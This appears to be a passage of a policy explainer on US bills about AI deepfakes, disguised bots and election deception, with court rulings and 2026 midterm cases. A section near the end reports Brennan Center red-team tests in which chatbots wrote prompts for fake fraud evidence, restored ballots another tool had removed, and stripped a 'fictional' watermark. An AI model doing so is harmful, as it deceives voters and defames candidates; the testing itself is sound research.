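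The bill's wording is narrower than the announcement, which described it as requiring crawlers to identify themselves. Using a stealth bot would be illegal only if its visits were reasonably likely to damage or burden the site's technical or commercial operation. A separate provision, without that condition, bans intentionally disguising a bot as a human user "in connection with a generative AI model or service."

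The FTC could sue violators for up to $53,000 per violation and ask a court to stop them. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, unless a federal case against the same defendant over the same violation was already under way. The bill would not authorize the FTC to write detailed rules, so judges would have to decide what counts as an adequate description of a bot's purpose. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Lee sits.

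### A fake sexual video and a fake speech

If an anonymous account posts a realistic AI-made video of a congressional candidate having sex ten days before an election, the candidate can demand its removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the platform has 48 hours to comply. That is fast by legal standards, but a video posted later could stay up through the last weekend of the campaign. Prosecutors could also charge whoever knowingly posted it, but they would have to show that what the video depicts is not "a matter of public concern." A defendant might argue that a candidate's private conduct is a matter of public concern, to which the obvious reply is that the conduct never took place.

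If the DEFIANCE Act were law, the candidate could also sue the person who made the video and any rival's consultant who ordered it. The candidate would first have to identify them, and a court would be unlikely to award any money before election day. The threat of a six-figure judgment might still deter a domestic consultant, but it would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service.

The next day, the account posts a second fake, which shows the candidate, fully clothed, announcing a withdrawal from the race. This video might lose the candidate more votes than the first, but neither act covers it because both apply only to intimate images. They also wouldn't cover audio, whether a robocall making the same announcement in a cloned voice or a sexually explicit recording. The candidate could deny the story, complain under the platform's own rules or sue for defamation, and some states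 have laws on election deepfakes. Disclaimers on political ads and bans on candidate impersonation are aimed at this second kind of video.

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would not cover either video if a person uploaded it by hand. Its ban on disguised bots might apply if the account's owner used AI agents posing as local voters to spread the videos, because the bill's definition of a bot includes AI agents that access a website. The FTC could then seek penalties for the false accounts, but the bill would not require anyone to remove or label the videos. This would be an unusual use of the bill, since its supporters talk almost entirely about scraping.

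## Bills on election deepfakes and the case for and against them

Several bills in Congress would address election deepfakes, such as a fake speech by a candidate or false voting instructions in a cloned voice. Some would ban the deception, some would require a label, and one would give election officials guidance on how to respond. None has become law. Lee was not an original cosponsor of the main House bill of any of these three kinds, and she has made no known public comment on those bills.

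### Banning deceptive deepfakes of candidates

Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (H.R. 5272) on September 10, 2025. It would make it illegal to knowingly distribute deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of a candidate for federal office to influence an election or raise money. The main test is whether a reasonable person, considering the material and where it appeared, would believe the candidate really said or did what it shows. The ban would apply at any time, not only close to an election.

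The bill exempts satire and parody but does not define either. Broadcasters and streaming services could show a deepfake in news coverage if they made clear that its authenticity was in doubt. Newspapers and news sites could publish one if they stated that it did not accurately represent the candidate. The bill does not explicitly exempt a campaign that labels its own deepfake, but a prominent label would probably take most fakes outside the bill's definition, because a reasonable viewer would no longer believe them.

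Enforcement would fall mainly to the candidate, who could sue for damages and ask a court to stop the deepfake's distribution, a request the court would have to prioritize over other cases. The candidate would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than most civil cases require, and the court could make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Both rules should discourage candidates from suing over obvious jokes. Because the bill amends the main campaign finance law, the Federal Election Commission could probably enforce it too, though the text gives the commission no specific role.

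The ban would protect only federal candidates. It would usually not cover a fake of a county elections supervisor announcing a new polling place, or a fake video of a wrecked drop box that mentioned no candidate.

The House sent the bill to the Committee on House Administration, the parent committee of Lee's subcommittee. It had seen no further action as of April 2026, according to Congress's status record. By then the bill had four cosponsors, three of them Republicans: Brian Fitzpatrick, Tony Gonzales and Mark Alford. Lee was not a cosponsor, but neither were more than 400 other members, so her absence is weak evidence of opposition. A companion bill has been in the Senate Rules Committee since March 2025.

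### Requiring disclaimers and banning AI-made voter suppression

Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, took a broader approach in the *Securing Elections From AI Deception Act* (2024), or H.R. 8858. The bill would have criminalized using AI to intentionally deprive or defraud someone of the right to vote in a federal, state or local election. It listed deception about when, where and how to vote, who is eligible, how officials count ballots, and whom a person or candidate has endorsed. Violators could have gone to prison for up to a year.

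A separate part would have required a disclaimer on AI-generated content that imitated a candidate's image or voice, or that gave information about voting. Publishers could have used a short statement or a symbol made of the letters "AI" in a circle. Companies offering the AI software would have had to provide a way to add the disclaimer and, where technically feasible, make it hard to remove. The FTC would have enforced these rules.

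The disclaimer rule would have applied to accurate information too, so a campaign that used a chatbot to translate a correct list of polling places would have needed a disclaimer. The bill had no general exemption for news or satire, but the FTC could have made exceptions for content that was obviously synthetic. The bill did exempt individuals acting non-commercially, so a volunteer who posted a fake might not have been subject to either the ban or the disclaimer rule.

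Another section of the bill went well beyond elections. It would have barred developers and businesses from offering or using an AI system unless it was "safe and effective," which the bill defined through assessments of risks and benefits. A member could have objected to this section while supporting the ban on voter suppression.

Brown's bill had 47 original cosponsors, all Democrats, and Laurel Lee was not among them. The official text lists "Ms. Lee of Pennsylvania" and "Ms. Lee of California," who are Summer Lee and Barbara Lee. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Laurel Lee had not yet joined, and it lapsed in January 2025 without a vote.

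Members have since proposed similar measures. H.R. 9922, in the current Congress, would require a disclaimer on political ads that AI substantially generated or materially altered. Minor edits such as cropping would be exempt. An audio disclaimer would have to last at least four seconds, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. In the Senate, Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, has a bill against AI-driven voter suppression, which his office describes in *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026).

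### Guidance for election officials

The *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025) would give the EAC 60 days to write voluntary guidelines for election offices, in consultation with NIST. The guidelines would cover the risks and benefits of using AI to run elections, the cybersecurity risks, and how offices should respond when AI-generated information interferes with accurate information about voting. The EAC would also study how people used AI in the 2024 elections. The bill contains no penalties and would not restrict campaigns or require anything of them.

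Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, have led the bill in two Congresses. The Rules Committee approved their earlier version in May 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*, 2024), but it did not become law. They introduced the current version with Mark Kelly, another Democrat, in July 2025. The bill's July 31, 2026 deadline for the EAC's study has already passed.

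Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the House version, also called the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*, on May 10, 2024. Her six original cosponsors included two Republicans and Ted Lieu, co-chair of the AI task force. Lee was not among them, though the bill went to the Committee on House Administration.

This is the least controversial of the three approaches, and it resembles the voluntary equipment standards that Lee has praised. Its weakness is that officials have to trust the advice. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that many election officials would now refuse federal help because of the administration's false claims about elections and the departure of staff they knew. He was speaking mainly about cybersecurity support, but officials could distrust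 guidance on deepfakes for the same reasons.

### Lee's view of state and federal authority

The Constitution lets the states set the times, places and manner of congressional elections, and lets Congress override them. Lee generally favors leaving this work to the states. She backed the American Confidence in Elections Act, a broad Republican bill from 2023 whose findings describe the states' authority over elections as primary and Congress's role as secondary. In her May 2026 hearing statement, she presented federal grants, testing and guidance as support for the states' work.

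But she supports the SAVE Act, which would impose its proof-of-citizenship rule on every state, so her general preference for state authority doesn't settle what she would think of a federal deepfake law. A ban on candidate impersonation would also differ from federal rules on how counties run polling places, because it would restrict what campaigns and their supporters publish. Lee has not applied her view of state authority to AI-made election content in any known public statement.

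### Florida's law and the rulings in California

By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Most require only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

Florida's law on AI in political ads took effect in July 2024, two years after Lee left state office. It covers ads that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the intent was to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. The law allows such an ad if it prominently states that generative AI helped create it. Leaving out the disclaimer is a misdemeanor and can also bring civil fines. Anyone can file a complaint with the Florida Elections Commission. Lee has made no known public comment on the law.

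California went further, banning certain deceptive election content in the months around an election and, in a separate law, requiring large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. The ban allowed parody only with a label, and Kohls argued that a label of the required size would have filled his screen. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the ban under the First Amendment and the platform law under Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

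Kohls also challenged a ban in Minnesota, where a federal judge refused to block the law in January 2025. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, but found that it did not cover Kohls's labeled parodies and that a state legislator who had joined the suit had waited too long.

H.R. 5272 would probably have a better chance in court than California's ban. It exempts parody without requiring a label, and only the candidate in the deepfake could sue. California's ban also protected election officials and let people who had merely received the content sue. But H.R. 5272 would still restrict political speech based on its content, and courts rarely uphold such laws.

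### Speed of deception and freedom of speech

The best argument for new legislation is that an election has a fixed date. A company hurt by a false advertisement can win its customers back later, but a candidate who loses an election can't ask for another vote once the truth comes out. Early voting makes the problem worse, since voters usually can't change a ballot they have cast. Thessalia Merivaki, who studies elections at Georgetown University, told the Southern Maryland Chronicle that AI tools were likely to confuse voters "particularly closer to the election" (*Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI*, 2026). The same article cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which more than half of Americans lacked confidence that they could detect AI-generated content.

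Even with priority in court, a lawsuit under H.R. 5272 could come too late, as could one under the DEFIANCE Act. The ban would be useful mainly for deterring domestic campaigns and consultants.

Opponents answer that the Constitution protects political speech most strongly, including some false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors, and the justices did not accept that a statement loses protection simply because it is false. A campaign can already mislead people with a selective quotation or an actor, and opponents see no reason why the use of AI in a misleading ad should give judges more power over it. They also fear that politicians will sue critics over jokes.

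The dispute is partly about definitions. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* reported that the National Republican Senatorial Committee made deepfake videos of two Democrats, Senate leader Chuck Schumer and Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, reciting comments the two men had written. Under H.R. 5272, Talarico could argue that viewers would believe he had spoken on camera when he had not. The committee could answer that nobody learned anything false about his opinions. The bill's text seems to favor Talarico, because it covers a person's appearance and conduct as well as speech, but a campaign lawyer could reasonably want a clearer rule.

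Disclosure requirements are easier to defend because they still allow the speech, but they have drawbacks. Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democratic House candidate in Illinois, used AI to enhance the voice of Bobby Rush, a former congressman endorsing him, because throat cancer had damaged Rush's vocal cords. A general label might make voters suspicious of a genuine endorsement like this one. People who want to deceive voters are also the least likely to add a label.

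Another argument against the bills is that existing laws are enough. Defamation law, campaign finance rules and laws against voter intimidation already cover some deepfakes, and the 2024 Biden robocall led to a federal fine. But the fine depended on a false caller ID, and the criminal case ended in acquittal. A candidate suing for defamation also has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and the case can take years.

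The case is strongest for a narrow law against false voting instructions. Officials can usually check the facts involved, such as a date or an address, and satire is less of a problem. The Supreme Court noted in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The part of Brown's bill on false voting instructions would probably survive a challenge more easily than a ban on candidate deepfakes. There is little reason to limit such a law to AI, though, since a human caller can also give voters the wrong date.

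Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, doubts that any legislation can keep up with the technology. She told The American Prospect that lawmakers would be "addressing yesterday's problems." Her objection is stronger against rules about particular software or watermarks than against a ban on deceiving voters, which wouldn't need rewriting every time the tools improved.

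### AI deception in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI openly in 2026. Axios described a supposedly satirical ad in Kentucky that accused Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, of being in a "throuple" with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar. It used AI-generated scenes of the three holding hands and checking into a hotel. Another ad in the same race, with no apparent AI disclosure, showed Massie's rival, Ed Gallrein, abandoning President Trump in a foxhole. In Maine, a political action committee supporting one Republican candidate for governor ran an ad made entirely of deepfakes of another.

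Axios found that Republicans had used the technology more, but some Democrats had too. A Democratic House candidate in New York attacked Representative Elise Stefanik with an AI-generated video. This is likely to continue, partly because AI makes ads much cheaper to produce.

The Massie ad would be hard to judge under H.R. 5272, because a viewer who knew Congress well would take the relationship as a joke, but someone who saw only a few seconds of the hotel scene while scrolling might not. A disclosure requirement would be simpler to apply, but neither approach would have done much about the most serious foreign example.

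On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video that falsely accused Talarico of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a social network analysis company, and other researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to the Russian group Storm-1516. Nearly 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were still repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.

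Talarico could not realistically have collected damages from a Russian influence group. H.R. 5272 would apply to an American who reposted the video knowing it was fake, but not to someone who believed it was real. The bill does not specifically require platforms to remove anything, and it does not cover chatbots that repeat a false claim. In this case, a quick decision by X mattered more than anything a court could have done, though hundreds of thousands of people had already watched the video.

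These cases document the use of deepfakes but don't show whether they affected votes. The view count for the Talarico video doesn't show how many viewers lived in Texas, believed the accusation or changed their minds because of it. Broader counts have the same limitation. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reported that NewsGuard, which tracks online falsehoods, recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms by October 26. NewsGuard did not say that all of them were AI-generated.

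The 2024 election is a reason for caution about large claims. The R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* concluded that AI's impact was far smaller than people had feared. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* found that AI did not drive two of the main false stories late in the campaign, including the one about immigrants eating pets. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so 2024 is a poor guide to what they can do now, but it shows that a false story can spread widely without them.

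### The Brennan Center's chatbot tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested whether chatbots would endorse election falsehoods and whether AI tools would help people create them. Researchers first posed as sympathetic users and presented six chatbots with false claims from the profiles and social media posts of election deniers, pressing further when a chatbot disagreed. All six rejected every conspiracy theory, which surprised Norden because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

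They were less reliable on details. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third had a factual error, and a third had a broken link or misleading citation. Some of the broken links led to federal pages that the administration had removed.

The researchers then tried to produce fake evidence of election fraud. They asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for it, and most refused, but Grok wrote them. Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes images of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and of a raid on a voter registration drive that never took place. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots, most failed to identify them as fake, even when they had made the images themselves.

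Some safeguards were easy to get around. Runway, an image and video generator, replaced the ballots in one requested scene with ordinary mail. When the researchers uploaded the result to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, it did. A faster version of ChatGPT also removed a "fictional" watermark that a slower version would not leave out, which is relevant to the disclaimer bills.

In October the team repeated the image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. Its ChatGPT now answered the prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

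The tests show how easily someone could make this material, but not how many people did so or how many voters saw it. H.R. 5272 would not cover most of the fakes that Ahmed described, because they show ballots, documents and invented events, not candidates.

### Prospects for 2027

The pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will then take control of the House. Before the midterms, Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the Committee on House Administration, told Axios that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority if his party won. He has a bill to require disclosure in political ads and said he had discussed the issue with people in the AI industry. A House majority could pass a bill like his without Republican votes, but the Senate would also have to pass it, and President Trump would have to sign it unless Congress overrode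 his veto.

Lee will lose her subcommittee chair when the majority changes. On November 18, 2026, she announced a bid to become the top Republican on the House Judiciary Committee. VoteWiser's *Laurel Lee* reproduces a Politico report that quotes her letter to colleagues. In the quoted passages, she emphasizes her experience as a judge and prosecutor and her readiness to handle an attempt to impeach Trump, but does not mention AI.

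She is running against Lance Gooden of Texas and Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin. Boggioni reports in *Jim Jordan's promotion sets off GOP war as Trump troubles loom* that some people close to the race think Gooden is ahead. Lee's support for Ron DeSantis in the 2024 presidential primary may count against her. The House Republican Steering Committee is due to choose in the second week of December. The Judiciary Committee has jurisdiction over the DEFIANCE Act, so winning would give Lee more influence over legislation on sexual deepfakes. Bills on deepfakes of candidates would still go mainly to the Committee on House Administration.
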